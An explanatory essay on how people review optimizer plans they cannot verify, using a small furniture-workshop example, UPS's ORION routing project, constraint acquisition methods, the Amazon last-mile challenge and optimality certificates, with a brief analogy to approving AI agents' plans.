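# What operations research practice teaches about overseeing plans humans cannot verify

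## What an optimizer does and why its plans are hard to check

Operations research is the use of mathematics and the scientific method to decide how an organization should run, such as which roads its trucks should take, how many of each product its factories should make, and who should work which shift. It began in Britain in the late 1930s, as the country prepared for war with Germany. *The futures of OR* (Pidd, 2001) describes how it spread to the American war effort and then through much of business and government. Much of this work is now done with an optimizer, which is software that searches for the plan that scores best on a written objective while satisfying written constraints.

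An optimizer's plans are often too large for anyone to check by hand, but someone, the reviewer, still has to approve, change or reject them. Reviewers have done this for decades, sometimes well and sometimes badly, and companies and researchers have often measured the results. Operations research is therefore useful for studying how people can oversee plans they could not have made themselves, including, lately, plans written by AI.

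### A workshop with two products

Before an optimizer can produce a plan, someone has to write a planning model (not an AI model), which consists of an objective, constraints, and data. The objective is the quantity to maximize or minimize, such as profit or miles driven. A constraint is a rule the plan must obey, such as the capacity of a truck or a promised delivery time. The data supply the numbers for the objective and constraints. A feasible plan obeys every constraint, and an optimal plan is a feasible plan that no other feasible plan beats on the objective.

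Take a workshop that makes x desks and y tables. A desk earns a profit of 40 and a table earns 30. Each piece of furniture needs one unit of assembly time, and there are 100 units. A desk needs two units of wood and a table needs one, and there are 160 units. So the planning model is:

- maximize 40x + 30y
- assembly: x + y ≤ 100
- wood: 2x + y ≤ 160
- x and y are zero or more

The optimal plan is 60 desks and 40 tables, for a profit of 3,600. Here it is beside some alternatives.

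| Desks | Tables | Assembly used (of 100) | Wood used (of 160) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 3,000 |
| 80 | 0 | 80 | 160 | 3,200 |
| 59 | 41 | 100 | 159 | 3,590 |
| **60** | **40** | **100** | **160** | **3,600** |
| 61 | 38 | 99 | 160 | 3,580 |
| 70 | 40 | 110 | 180 | 4,000 (not feasible) |

The 60-desk plan uses up both the assembly time and the wood, and making one more or one fewer desk would reduce profit. A 61st desk would need two more units of wood, so the workshop would have to give up two tables, gaining 40 but losing 60. Dropping a desk would free enough assembly time for only one more table, so the workshop would lose 40 and gain 30.

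A heuristic is a method that finds good plans without proving them best. In the workshop, one heuristic is to make as many desks as the wood allows, because a desk earns more than a table. That gives 80 desks and a profit of 3,200. Another is to make only tables, because wood is scarce and a table earns 30 per unit of wood while a desk earns 20. That gives a profit of 3,000. A manager could reasonably defend either rule, but both miss the optimal plan because each is based on a single fact, and the answer depends on how the two limits interact.

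The workshop has 4,731 feasible plans if we count only whole desks and tables. A spreadsheet could score all of them, so a reviewer could check the optimizer's work by redoing it. This quickly becomes impractical as problems grow.

### A driver with 150 stops

Consider a delivery driver with 150 stops, the sort of problem for which UPS built its routing software. There are 150 choices for the first stop, 149 for the next, and so on down to one. Multiplying these together gives 150 factorial possible orders, about 10 to the power 262. A computer that scored a trillion orders every second would need roughly 10 to the power 243 years to get through them. (With ten stops there are about 3.6 million orders, and the same computer would finish at once.)

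Optimizers avoid listing every order. Some discard many routes at once. If the first ten stops already take so long that no way of finishing the route could beat a complete route already found, the optimizer can discard every route that begins the same way. That eliminates about 10 to the power 241 routes without looking at any of them. Other optimizers use heuristics. One heuristic builds a route by always driving to the nearest unvisited stop, then tries small repairs, such as reversing a stretch of the route, and keeps those that shorten it. It stops when no small repair improves the route, though a very different route might still be shorter.

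With either approach, the record of the search is far too long for a reviewer to follow, and inspecting the finished plan reveals less than one might expect. Suppose the driver's route passes a customer at nine in the morning and comes back at two. This might be a mistake. Or the driver might need to reach someone else before ten, in which case stopping at nine would make the day worse. Or the planning model might be missing something every driver knows, such as a street that school traffic blocks at two. A reviewer can't distinguish these cases from the map alone. Even the workshop plan presents a mild version of this problem, because a reviewer who knows that desks earn more will want to know why it contains 40 tables.

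### Three questions inside "is this plan good?"

Part of the trouble is that "is this plan good?" bundles together questions that need quite different evidence:

- Does the plan obey the written constraints?
- Is it the best plan by the written objective?
- Do the constraints and the objective describe what people want?

Checking a plan against the written constraints takes only arithmetic. For 60 desks and 40 tables, 60 + 40 is 100 and 2 × 60 + 40 is 160, so the plan meets both limits. Nobody needs to trust the optimizer or know how it found the plan. Checking a plan against a million constraints takes a computer, but the program is still simple and does no searching, and someone other than the optimizer's maker can write it.

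Calling a plan the best means claiming that no other plan is better, including the plans nobody looked at. The 80-desk plan passes every arithmetic check but earns 400 less profit than the best plan, and a reviewer can't see this from the plan alone. To settle the claim, the reviewer needs either a better plan, which would refute it, or a proof that none exists. Such proofs are available for many planning problems, and some are surprisingly short.

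No calculation inside the planning model can show that the model describes what people want. Suppose the workshop's owner has promised a customer 50 tables, but the model doesn't include the promise. The plan of 60 desks and 40 tables still meets the exact definitions of feasible and optimal, but it breaks the promise. With the promise added as a constraint, the best plan becomes 50 desks and 50 tables, for 3,500. To catch the mistake, someone would have had to ask the owner or read a letter from the customer.

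In their textbook *Fundamentals of Operations Research*, Ackoff and Sasieni define an optimal solution as the one that does best on the model's measure of performance within the model's constraints. They warn that because a model never describes a problem exactly, its optimal solution is never the single best answer to the real problem. It is at most a good approximation, and only if the model is good. "Optimal" therefore means much less than a manager who hears it in a presentation would think.

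### Why managers did not use the models

John Little, an operations researcher at MIT, complained in the first sentence of *Models and Managers* (1970) that managers "practically never use" the models that management scientists offered them. In *Comments on "Models and Managers"* (2004), he called it "a protest paper" and reviewed the obstacles he had seen at the time. Good models were hard to find, since many published ones left out the things a manager could control. Good numbers to put into them were even harder to find. Managers did not understand the models, so they rejected them as black boxes and fell back on very simple reasoning, often about one variable at a time. Most models were also incomplete on critical issues, often because nobody had a credible measurement of the missing part.

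Only one of these complaints concerns the manager's understanding. The others are about models that left out important factors or used poor numbers, and managers were right to distrust them. In *Models and Managers*, Little said a model should be simple (easy to understand); robust (hard to get absurd answers from); easy to control; adaptive as new information comes in; as complete as possible, even if this means using judgement in place of data; and easy to communicate with. He did not think better mathematics was the cure. The paper's worked example was a program for setting advertising budgets, which several product managers were trying out at the time.

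The early evidence that Little reviews on whether models of this sort improve decisions is mixed. Two field experiments and a laboratory study found that people made better decisions when they used a model that included their own estimates. But in two further sets of laboratory experiments, Chakravarti, Mitchell and Staelin found that people with such a model made worse decisions on average. So decisions can get worse even when a model contains a manager's own judgement and the manager is willing to use it.

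Little added a qualification from Marshall Fisher, who had spent twenty years building logistics and scheduling systems. In Fisher's experience, companies use models in one of two ways. Some models run without human involvement, such as those that route vehicles overnight or set reorder points for millions of combinations of store and product. These need a very accurate model and a powerful algorithm, but people accept them as black boxes after a period of validation. Other models support a manager who stays closely involved, and there, Fisher wrote, "simplicity and transparency beats complex optimization every time". Most of Fisher's failures came from giving a sophisticated black box to a manager who was responsible for the result and would not carry out advice that made no sense to them. This is one practitioner's recollection in an email, but it suggests two separate grounds for trusting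 a plan, which are understanding it and having seen many earlier plans turn out well. Little agreed that people could come to trust complex models after enough demonstrations that they were valid. He also noticed that managers used some models without realizing it. Companies that sold supermarket data had built models into their figures, and managers called the results "data".

Russell Ackoff gave a harsher diagnosis from inside the field. He had been president of the Operations Research Society of America in the 1950s and had co-written one of the first operations research textbooks. He opened *The Future of Operational Research is Past* (1979) by saying that American operations research "is dead even though it has yet to be buried", according to *Memories of Russ Ackoff (1919-2009)* (2009), an obituary from INFORMS, the field's main professional society. The paper attacked the field's idea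 of optimization, its pursuit of objectivity and the influence of universities on its practice.

Ackoff held academics and the professional societies mainly responsible, and accepted some of the blame because he had helped to start both. *Emergence, reverence, and irrelevance* (2003), a post on the blog McGee's Musings, reproduces a passage in which he says that by the mid-1960s most American courses had teachers who had never practised the subject. Students learned techniques and then looked for situations to use them on, whereas in the early years the problem had determined the method. According to Pidd, Ackoff accused practitioners of having "sought, selected and distorted" problems until a favourite technique would fit.

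This rested on Ackoff's claim that managers face "messes", tangles of changing problems that affect one another, so that solving one in isolation may not help. His remedy was to plan continuously, with people and not for them. A practitioner's reply, *Problems of Quantitative Models in Large Management Information Systems*, conceded that managers face messes and admitted that the profession kept inserting its models into them anyway.

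Looking back after twenty years, Pidd finds Ackoff's critique partly right. Methods that help groups to structure a messy problem did catch on, at least in Britain. But if Ackoff meant that heavy mathematics would have no part in strategy, he was wrong, because dynamic pricing relies on large optimization models. Pidd adds that Ackoff never denied the value of optimization for tactical jobs such as scheduling, so the critique applies less to a delivery route than to a corporate strategy. The field's troubles also had causes other than distrust. *Paradigm Change in Operations Research*, a history of the British debate, traces the "crisis of confidence" of the 1970s partly to the end of the postwar boom, when companies shrank or closed their operations research groups.

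Little blamed models that were incomplete and hard to understand, and Ackoff blamed a profession that had put its techniques ahead of the problems. Neither mainly complained that optimizers miscalculated. Most of the damage came from differences between the planning model and what people wanted, and a proof of optimality doesn't help with those. Pidd writes that analysts who forget this tend to conclude that a rational calculation must be correct, treat implementation as a matter of selling it, and regard anyone who disagrees as irrational. But the person who disagrees may be the only one who knows about the 50 tables.

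The old complaint persists despite enormous improvements in computing. DeJans (2026), in *The Fifth Column*, describes a production planning model at a very large manufacturer. The first prototype took a few weeks to build and solved in a minute or two, but years passed before the company was ready to trust its answers. When the planners received an optimal plan, they objected to an awkward sequence of machine changeovers and to the assumption that a volatile supplier would increase deliveries smoothly. DeJans concluded that optimality is "necessary but not sufficient" for a plan that people can carry out. The planners later chose plans slightly short of optimal, so even "necessary" seems too strong. DeJans helped build the system, now works for the optimization company Gurobi, and does not name the manufacturer, so readers have to take the story largely on trust.

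### Why the record bears on AI

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a task in several steps. The person who must approve its plan is in a similar position to a dispatcher or production manager who must approve an optimizer's plan. Neither could have produced the plan or can retrace how the software arrived at it, but both answer for the result. Operations research offers a long, measured history of people approving such plans. A company can count miles, costs and late deliveries, and can compare what the optimizer recommended with what people did. The record leans towards success, because failures do not enter prize competitions and much of the published casework that Little points to comes from finalists for a prize for achievement in the field.

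An optimizer's plan comes with a written objective and constraints, but an AI agent may be working from a few sentences of instruction, so a reviewer has much less to check the agent's plan against.

Alderson (2025), in *Operations Analysis and Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture from the Naval Postgraduate School, also draws a warning from research on automation. Giving a machine more of the work changes the job of the person beside it, although people imagine that the machine will take over one task and leave everything else alone. Automated tools can sharpen the skills of people who are already proficient, but skills can also fade from disuse. A dispatcher who has planned routes by hand for twenty years knows a good deal that helps in reviewing a computer's route, but the next dispatcher may lack that knowledge because they have never planned one.

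## Finding the constraints nobody wrote down

The promise of 50 tables was an unwritten constraint, a rule that people follow in practice but that is missing from the planning model. Most planning models lack many such rules. Constraint elicitation means getting them from people, records or past decisions so that someone can write them down. The best documented case comes from the parcel company UPS, where missing constraints nearly ended a project that later won the field's best-known prize.

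### The routes UPS could not use

UPS planned its deliveries carefully long before it had an optimizer. From the 1970s, an industrial engineer would arrange the streets of a small area into one continuous path, called the base route, which stayed in use for two years or more. The engineer tried to keep travel time down, reach business customers early in the day and avoid traffic. A local planner then divided the base route among three to five vans, and loaders filled each van's shelves in roughly the order of the route. Drivers followed the route loosely, and UPS taught them to depart from it when the day's packages made that sensible.

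In the 2000s UPS began work on ORION, an optimizer that decides the order of one driver's stops. Holland, Levis and colleagues (2017), who worked on the project, describe it in *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*. They began with the textbook problem of finding the cheapest order in which to visit a set of places, reaching each one within its permitted hours. Laboratory tests indicated savings. A team then drove the routes in a car, with a tablet that simulated the deliveries and recalculated the route whenever a delay would make the driver late. After several months and some improvements, they concluded that UPS's drivers could not use the routes. UPS halted the tests and gave the team 12 months to prove the concept or shut the project down.

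The team sorted the causes into software, data, and the company's existing methods and metrics. The software produced routes that changed shape from day to day and ignored how the loaders had filled the van, so a driver would have had to hunt for packages at each stop. It scheduled deliveries to businesses near the end of the day, although businesses expected them early and the driver would be coming back late in the day anyway to collect outgoing packages. The old regular pattern had also let drivers do things like stay away from a school as the children came out. The data problem was the map, which put customers in the wrong places and gave travel times that were well off. As for methods and metrics, some of UPS's long-standing practices and performance measures worked against what ORION was supposed to achieve. (The authors do not say which ones.)

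A check against the written constraints would have caught almost none of this, because nobody had written a constraint about shelves or schools.

### Months on a single route

UPS had delivered packages for a century, and its drivers and engineers knew, in a sense, what a good route was. But the company had few written rules and many guidelines that people read differently. The operations researchers on the team saw a textbook routing problem, while the industrial engineers judged the results by UPS's existing methods. Everyone agreed that routes needed some consistency but couldn't define it unambiguously. They argued heatedly, and progress stopped.

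The team started making progress again by building routes by hand. They took one route from Lancaster, Pennsylvania, corrected its map and collected several days of delivery data. Then they worked through it with a program much like a video game, in which the player picks the next customer and the computer works out the best way to finish the route and shows the total cost. They spent months on that one route before adding a few more. They eventually saw that the base route already contained much of the consistency they had been trying to define.

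The repair is easy to state mathematically. Let D be a customer's position in the route, so that D = 1 is the starting point. The team matched past deliveries to the base route and read off a lower bound L and an upper bound U for each customer's position. A customer who would have come third on one day and tenth on another might get L = 3 and U = 10. The planning model then contains, for every customer:

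- D + e ≥ L
- D − f ≤ U
- e and f are zero or more

Here e is how many places too early the customer comes, and f is how many places too late. The objective adds a penalty for each of these places to the costs of travel, waiting and missed delivery times. If the penalty is 2 dollars a place, putting the customer thirteenth makes f equal to 3 and adds 6 dollars, so the optimizer will do it only if that saves more than 6 dollars on the rest of the route. These constraints are soft, meaning the optimizer can break them by incurring the penalty. A hard upper bound of 10 would rule out position 11 however much it saved.

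Planners can change the bounds. During the Christmas season, when vans are packed and finding a parcel is slow, a planner can require the route to stay close to the base route.

The team accounted for safety by raising the travel cost between pairs of customers where going directly from one to the other would involve a zigzag or a left turn across traffic. Without this change, the lowest-cost route along a busy street might zigzag between the two sides, whereas UPS trains its drivers to finish one side first. Writing all this down was easier than developing a heuristic that respected the bounds, which took a lot of experimentation.

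### Maps, money and the drivers who still do better

In 2008 UPS tried ORION on every route at a small center in York, Pennsylvania, with about 20 drivers. The overall result did not improve until UPS added people to correct its internal data and the map, simulate the routes and train the drivers.

This preparation threatened the whole project. The team first estimated that preparing one route would take 17 person-days, much of it spent correcting maps, and they had trouble justifying that much work. They cut it to six person-days by using location data from the vans and the drivers' handheld computers, along with new tools for editing maps. Over 55,000 routes, the difference is about 600,000 person-days.

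Holland and colleagues put the cost of building and deploying ORION at $295 million, while INFORMS's *‘ORION’ delivers success for UPS* (2016) puts it at $250 million. ORION had saved $320 million by December 2015, and UPS expected that at full deployment it would save $300 million to $400 million a year and cut driving by 100 million miles a year. A finance group inside UPS with no stake in the project verified the savings, and the company tracked each center before, during and after it switched. But these are UPS's own figures, and Holland and colleagues reported them in a paper written for a prize competition. The figures do not separate the effect of the added constraints from the effects of better maps, training and closer attention from management.

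According to the paper, ORION is a heuristic that misses things a person would easily notice, and one algorithm still does not fully suit 55,000 drivers. Some drivers do better than ORION, sometimes because the data are deficient and sometimes because a person can exercise judgement. Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs* reports that UPS therefore kept encouraging drivers to use their own judgement. A driver running ahead of schedule, for instance, could make an extra stop nearby.

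UPS never quite finished eliciting its unwritten constraints. It gave field staff a key that sent a puzzling route, with all its data and a question, to the operations research group. The group used these reports to answer the user, improve the algorithm and find errors in the data.

### What a factory scheduler does all day

Researchers had found the same problem in factories more than twenty years earlier. A group at Carnegie Mellon University that was building a scheduling program, ISIS, studied a plant that made steam turbine blades. The plant produced thousands of styles of blade, and the part the group studied had 100 to 200 orders in progress at any time. Fox, Allen and colleagues (1983) report in *ISIS* that the plant's scheduler spent only 10 to 20 percent of his time scheduling. He spent the rest talking to other employees to find out what other constraints should affect an order.

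The figure comes from discussions at one plant, and the authors describe no time study, so it is better read as an informed impression than a measurement. The account of how the scheduler worked is at least as useful. He sent a proposed schedule to people in every department, and any of them could reply with information that changed it. For example, a tool might be away for repair, or a machine might be unable to hold a blade of the required length. Presumably few of these people could have listed their constraints in advance, but they could recognize a schedule that wouldn't work.

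The group found more than twenty kinds of constraints, from due dates and tool requirements to the stability of the schedule itself. One category was preference. A floor supervisor might want a job on one machine rather than another, probably because of cost or quality, but the plant lacked the information to work out the actual cost. Such a preference can reflect real knowledge, but an outsider can't tell it from a whim because nobody has recorded the reasons for it.

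In *ISIS* (1984), Fox and Smith described determining and satisfying a large variety of constraints as the crux of scheduling. McKay, Safayeni and Buzacott reported a preliminary field study in *Job-Shop Scheduling Theory* (1988). They found that the theoretical approach did not represent real job shops (factories that make varied products to order) and applied only to situations that were "fundamentally static". If they are right, finding the constraints once is not enough, because next month's may be different.

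### Finding a rule with yes-or-no questions

The turbine scheduler circulated a draft and waited for complaints. Constraint acquisition algorithms do something similar, and the active ones rely on a user's answers to questions. *Partial Queries for Constraint Acquisition* (Bessiere, Carbonnel and colleagues, 2020) describes one called QuAcq, which suits a user who can tell a good schedule from a bad one but can't state the rules.

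Suppose the workshop has to sand a tabletop, varnish it, and cut some legs. Each job takes an hour and can be done in hour 1, 2 or 3. The owner knows two rules that nobody has written down. Sanding must come before varnishing, and nobody may cut wood during varnishing, because the dust ruins the finish.

QuAcq starts with a list of candidate constraints. Here, the candidates for each pair of jobs are that the first comes before the second, that the second comes before the first, and that the two are in different hours, which makes nine in total. The program then proposes schedules that each break at least one remaining candidate while obeying every rule found so far.

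| Proposed schedule | Owner's answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Sand in hour 1, varnish in 2, cut in 1 | Yes | The schedule breaks five candidates, so none of them is a real rule. Four are left. |
| Sand in 1, varnish in 2, cut in 3 | Yes | "Cut before varnish" goes. Three are left. |
| All three in hour 2 | No | The schedule breaks all three, so at least one is real. A search begins. |
| Sand and varnish in hour 2, ignoring cutting | No | There is a rule between sanding and varnishing. |
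| Sand in 2, varnish in 1, ignoring cutting | No | Different hours are not enough, so the rule is "sand before varnish". |
| Sand in 1, varnish in 2, cut in 2 | No | The only candidate left is "varnish and cut in different hours", so it is real. |

The program finds both rules in six questions. There are 27 ways to place the three jobs, and the rules allow six of them. A "yes" lets the program discard every candidate rule that the schedule breaks. A "no" means only that the schedule breaks at least one rule, so the program then shows the owner parts of the schedule to find out which jobs are involved.

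If the program can ask only about complete schedules, the number of questions it needs can grow exponentially with the number of jobs. With partial schedules, QuAcq finds a broken constraint by repeatedly splitting the jobs in half, so the number of questions grows with the logarithm of the schedule's size. Halving a list of 1,000 jobs down to one takes about ten steps, and a list of 2,000 takes one more. The total number of questions for all constraints is then polynomial.

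A polynomial number of questions can still be a lot for a busy person. With 150 jobs there are 11,175 pairs, and three candidate constraints per pair make 33,525. Bessiere and colleagues' examples of active learning are ones where software could answer the questions, such as an expert system for finding electrical faults in Airbus aircraft, or a robot simulator. They also point out that the questions only have to establish general rules, which a company can reuse for years, and that QuAcq needs fewer questions if someone supplies the known constraints.

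A user who can say more than yes or no helps even more. If the owner says "the trouble is between the varnishing and the cutting", the program can skip the search for the jobs involved, and if she names the rule, it can skip the rest as well. Other types of question also reduce the total, but *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* (2021) notes that they demand more expertise from the user. The same paper compares QuAcq with a rival, MultiAcq, whose number of questions per constraint grows in direct proportion to the size of the example.

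All these guarantees assume that the answers are correct. Suppose the owner forgets about the dust and says yes to the last schedule in the table. The program deletes the dust rule and never tests it again, since it only proposes schedules that break a remaining candidate. The finished model allows nine schedules, three of which ruin the varnish. A mistaken "no" can exclude a good schedule. Suppose the owner rejects the second schedule only because the workshop has always done its cutting first. That schedule breaks only one remaining candidate, "cut before varnish", so the program records the habit as a rule without further questions.

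*Guided Bottom-Up Interactive Constraint Acquisition* (2023) states another assumption, that the list of candidates must be able to express the true rules, so someone still has to guess what kinds of rule might exist. If the list contains only constraints on pairs of jobs, no number of questions will uncover a rule such as "no more than two noisy jobs before nine".

Research on these weaknesses is young. *Learning Size Independent Constraint Models from Input Data* (2026) mentions work on questions that users cannot answer. It describes work on noisy data as recent and still without a clearly defined realistic use case. This is a little surprising, because people are often unsure or wrong about their own rules.

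### Learning from the routes drivers drove

Companies usually have records of what their planners and drivers did, and learning the constraints from these would avoid the need to question anyone. The largest public test of this idea was the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge, which Amazon ran with MIT in 2021.

*Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022) explains that Amazon's drivers often deviated from the routes its software computed. *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023) lists some of what experienced drivers consider and planning models leave out, including good parking spots, narrow streets and slow traffic. Amazon therefore asked entrants in the challenge to predict the order in which an experienced driver would visit a set of stops, rather than to find the shortest route.

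*2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes the data. Entrants received 6,112 training routes that drivers had followed in 2018 in five American metropolitan areas, and the organizers tested the entrants' programs on 3,072 others. Amazon labelled each training route as high, medium or low quality, using measures of driver experience, customer satisfaction and productivity. All the test routes were high quality.

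Cook, Held and Helsgaun won the $100,000 first prize with the method described in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021). The rules allowed 12 hours of computing to prepare a model, enough to train a large neural network, but the winners used 109 seconds. They looked for regularities in the routes drivers had taken, turned these into constraints, and gave the constraints to an optimizer that otherwise minimized travel time.

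Drivers tended to finish one of Amazon's planning zones, which had about seven stops each, before moving to the next. The program borrowed the order of the zones from a past route that shared many of them. The zone codes also had a pattern. One driver went through zones 1, 2 and 3 of group D, then 3, 2 and 1 of group C, then 1 and 2 of group B, reversing direction with each new group. Adding these patterns as constraints brought the predictions steadily closer to the routes drivers took. In the contest's scoring, zero is a perfect match and a random order scores about 0.92.

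| Constraints given to the optimizer | Score |
|---|---|
| None (shortest travel time) | 0.070 |
| Finish each zone before leaving it | 0.049 |
| Also follow the zone order of a similar past route | 0.033 |
| Also follow the patterns in the zone codes | 0.020 |

These scores are for 1,107 of the high-quality training routes. In the contest itself the winners scored 0.0248, and the runners-up 0.0353.

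The result is impressive for such simple rules, but it is unclear whose rules they are. The drivers started from routes that Amazon's software proposed, and Amazon did not release those routes. Cook and colleagues say they cannot tell how far their method recovers the drivers' behaviour rather than Amazon's own planning process. Amazon also defined the zones. Some of what looks like the drivers' knowledge may therefore come from an older planning model.

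### Working backwards from a decision

Cook's team found their constraints partly by looking at lists of zone codes. Inverse optimization automates more of this by taking plans that people chose and finding an objective under which those choices are as close to optimal as possible.

Suppose the workshop's records show that the owner made 50 desks and 50 tables, for a profit of 3,500, when the optimal plan would have made 3,600. If the owner was optimizing something, the written objective is missing a consideration worth at least 100. An analyst might guess that it is a rule, "make at least 50 tables", and add a reward d for following it. The owner's plan is then worth 3,500 + d, while the best plan that ignores the rule is still worth 3,600, so any d of 100 or more explains the owner's choice.

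*An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (Holani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) does this for many past decisions and many candidate rules at once. The algorithm starts with guessed weights and finds the best plan under them. If that plan beats the one the planner chose, the algorithm adds the comparison to a list and picks new weights that best fit all the comparisons on the list. It repeats this until no new plan beats the planner's by more than the weights already allow for.

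They tested the method on a simulated planner who divided 15 products among three factories, with a hidden rule that no factory could make more than five. With limits on the number of products among the candidate rules, and 500 past plans to learn from, the method gave the limit of five a heavy weight at every factory and predicted new plans with a relative error below 0.005. Without such rules it failed in an instructive way. It gave all three parts of the objective the same weight, which made many plans look almost equally good and explained little. A missing constraint can thus lead an analyst to the wrong conclusion about what a planner wants. (The simulated planner followed its rule perfectly, of course, which makes it easier to read than a real one.)

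Rules about grouping zones also helped on the Amazon routes. The score, where lower is better, was 0.0633 using distance alone, 0.0571 after learning the costs of going between zones, and 0.0533 with the grouping rules added. The last score is still more than twice the winning score of 2021, but the method gives a reviewer a short list of weighted rules to read and dispute.

### Knowledge and bad habits look the same

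Learning from past behaviour can pick up mistakes as well as knowledge. In the workshop, a reward of 100 explains the owner's 50 tables equally well whether a customer is waiting for them or that customer closed down years ago and nobody has changed the routine. Holani and colleagues treat past decisions as approximately optimal, so their method gives a rule weight because people followed it, whether or not there is still a reason for it.

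The Amazon data show that this worry is realistic. The drivers' routes took 12.9 percent longer on average than the shortest ones, or about 23 minutes on a three-hour drive. Drivers surely spent some of that time to get easier parking or safer streets. Finishing one zone at a time alone accounts for a 3.5 percent increase, and it may save time in finding packages. But we cannot tell from the data how much of the remaining extra time was worthwhile. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) criticizes the challenge because predicting drivers' preferences does not necessarily minimize the cost of a route.

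Delivery times are a clearer case because an outsider can tell whether a delivery was on time. According to the estimated travel times in the data, the drivers of those 1,107 routes missed 647 delivery windows. In a simple version of their model, Cook and colleagues could eliminate these misses with little effect on the score. Requiring punctuality in their best version worsened the score from 0.0199 to 0.0215. The contest rewarded programs for matching the drivers' routes, so a program could score worse for being on time. Amazon had rated these routes high quality, but a route can be good overall and still contain errors, so choosing good examples to learn from helps less than one would hope.

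Managers can cause bad habits. In October 2007, the ORION team took UPS's vice president of industrial engineering on a simulated delivery run. Halfway through, he stopped the ride and asked whether the company had for years been "telling our drivers to do the wrong thing and rewarding them for it".

Yet the team had rescued ORION by putting the old base route back in. They made it a soft constraint, with a penalty for departing from the old pattern, so the optimizer could still depart from it when the saving was large enough. On average, its adjustments to the base route were better than the drivers' own. Local planners then began to study ORION's routes and revise the base routes, which brought further savings. A soft constraint also gives a reviewer something to investigate. If the optimizer incurs the penalty for the same customer day after day, either the old position is a habit that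 UPS should drop, or the penalty is too low because the planning model is missing a reason for that position.

Leaving out a real constraint can make a plan useless, as UPS found in its first round, but people usually notice quickly. Keeping a bad habit wastes a little money every day, and nobody complains because the plan looks normal. So it seems sensible to keep a doubtful rule at first as a soft constraint, and then look for the reason behind it. UPS also stayed close to the old pattern because drivers found it easier to adjust to routes like the ones they knew.

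An analyst can infer a possible rule from past decisions and even estimate its cost, but has to ask the owner about the tables to learn the reason for it.

### Asking in ordinary language

Language models offer a new way to ask owners about their constraints. An owner could say "you can't varnish while he's cutting, the dust gets everywhere", and the model could turn this into a constraint. That would ease one of the main difficulties with QuAcq, because nobody would have to list every possible type of rule in advance. It would also keep the reason with the rule, and a later reviewer needs that reason to tell whether the rule still applies.

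There is little evidence on how well this works. The published tests mostly cover a narrower task, in which a person has already stated the constraint and the model has to plan with it or translate it. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, added one-sentence constraints to standard planning problems. They had four reasoning models produce plans directly and, separately, write the problem in a formal language for other software to solve. The extra sentence consistently halved performance. Newer models are much stronger, so the size of the drop is probably out of date, but the experiment shows that a model can do well on standard problems and still struggle when one rule is added.

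*Constraint-aware Path Planning from Natural Language Instructions Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that reads routing constraints in plain language, proposes several routes, checks each one against the constraints and keeps the lowest-cost route. It performed strongly on problems with up to 20 locations, but a UPS driver has seven or eight times as many stops. For larger problems, the paper suggests that the language model only write the planning model and leave the search to a conventional optimizer. This seems the right division of labour for UPS routes for now, and it also leaves a written planning model that a reviewer can inspect.

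Neither study measures how often a language model would draw out a rule that the planner had not thought to mention, and there seem to be no published error rates for that kind of conversation. Drawing out such rules is harder than translation. At UPS, people who had worked on routes for years could not define consistency, even when colleagues pressed them to. They needed to see routes and argue about them.

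Proposing examples is therefore a good way to check a language model's translation too. Suppose the owner makes the remark about dust and the model writes "cut before varnish". The constraint looks plausible, and the owner might well approve it. But a program can generate a schedule that only this constraint forbids, with sanding in hour 1, varnishing in hour 2 and cutting in hour 3, and show it to the owner. She would say that nothing is wrong with it, which would show that the constraint is mistaken.

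## Checking a plan without trusting the optimizer

A feasibility checker is a simple program, separate from the optimizer, that tests a plan against the written constraints. For the driver with 150 stops, it adds up the travel times along the route and checks that every customer appears exactly once and that the van reaches each one within the permitted hours. This takes a few hundred additions and comparisons.

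The checker should work from the original requirements and data, and calculate the totals itself. Otherwise it will repeat any mistake in how the optimizer's files state the constraints, and miss any mistake in how the reported profit was added up.

### Proving that no plan is better

A feasibility checker can't show that a plan is the best one. For the workshop's 60 desks and 40 tables, that means ruling out all 4,730 other plans, but this takes only three lines of arithmetic:

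- 20 times the assembly constraint: 20x + 20y ≤ 2,000
- 10 times the wood constraint: 20x + 10y ≤ 1,600
- the two added together: 40x + 30y ≤ 3,600

The left side of the last line is the profit. Every feasible plan obeys both constraints, so none can earn more than 3,600. Making 60 desks and 40 tables earns exactly that.

The numbers 20 and 10 are a certificate, a short piece of evidence that lets someone confirm a result without repeating the search or knowing where the numbers came from. Other multipliers give true but weaker limits. For example, 40 times the assembly constraint shows only that profit can't exceed 4,000. For planning models like this one, with straight-line constraints and fractions allowed, a theorem guarantees that if there is a best plan, some set of multipliers gives a limit equal to that plan's profit.

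Operations researchers call these multipliers dual values, and each one is also a price. With one more unit of assembly time, the workshop could make 59 desks and 42 tables and earn 3,620, which is 20 more. With one more unit of wood, it could make 61 desks and 39 tables and earn 10 more. So the owner should accept an extra unit of assembly time at a cost of 15 and refuse it at 25. The prices hold only over a range. Beyond 160 units of assembly time, wood is the only limit, and more time is worth nothing. (Dual values can also help to explain a plan to the people who have to use it.)

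### Whole numbers and the optimality gap

The workshop's best plan happens to come out in whole numbers. Suppose a redesigned desk needs three units of wood instead of two, and the workshop has 161 units. The best multipliers are then 25 and 5, which prove a limit of 3,305. Only a plan with 30.5 desks and 69.5 tables reaches that limit. The best whole-number plan is 30 desks and 70 tables, for 3,300, but the multipliers alone don't prove that it is the best.

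An optimizer can complete the proof by splitting it into cases. Any whole-number plan has either at most 30 desks or at least 31.

- With at most 30 desks, add 30 times the assembly constraint to 10 times "x ≤ 30". Profit is at most 3,000 + 300 = 3,300.
- With at least 31 desks, 30 times the wood constraint gives 90x + 30y ≤ 4,830. Profit is 50x less than the left side, and 50x is at least 1,550, so profit is at most 3,280.

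Neither case allows more than 3,300, which completes the proof. In a large problem, each case may need splitting again, and there can be millions of cases. Companies therefore often stop the optimizer early and accept the best plan it has found.

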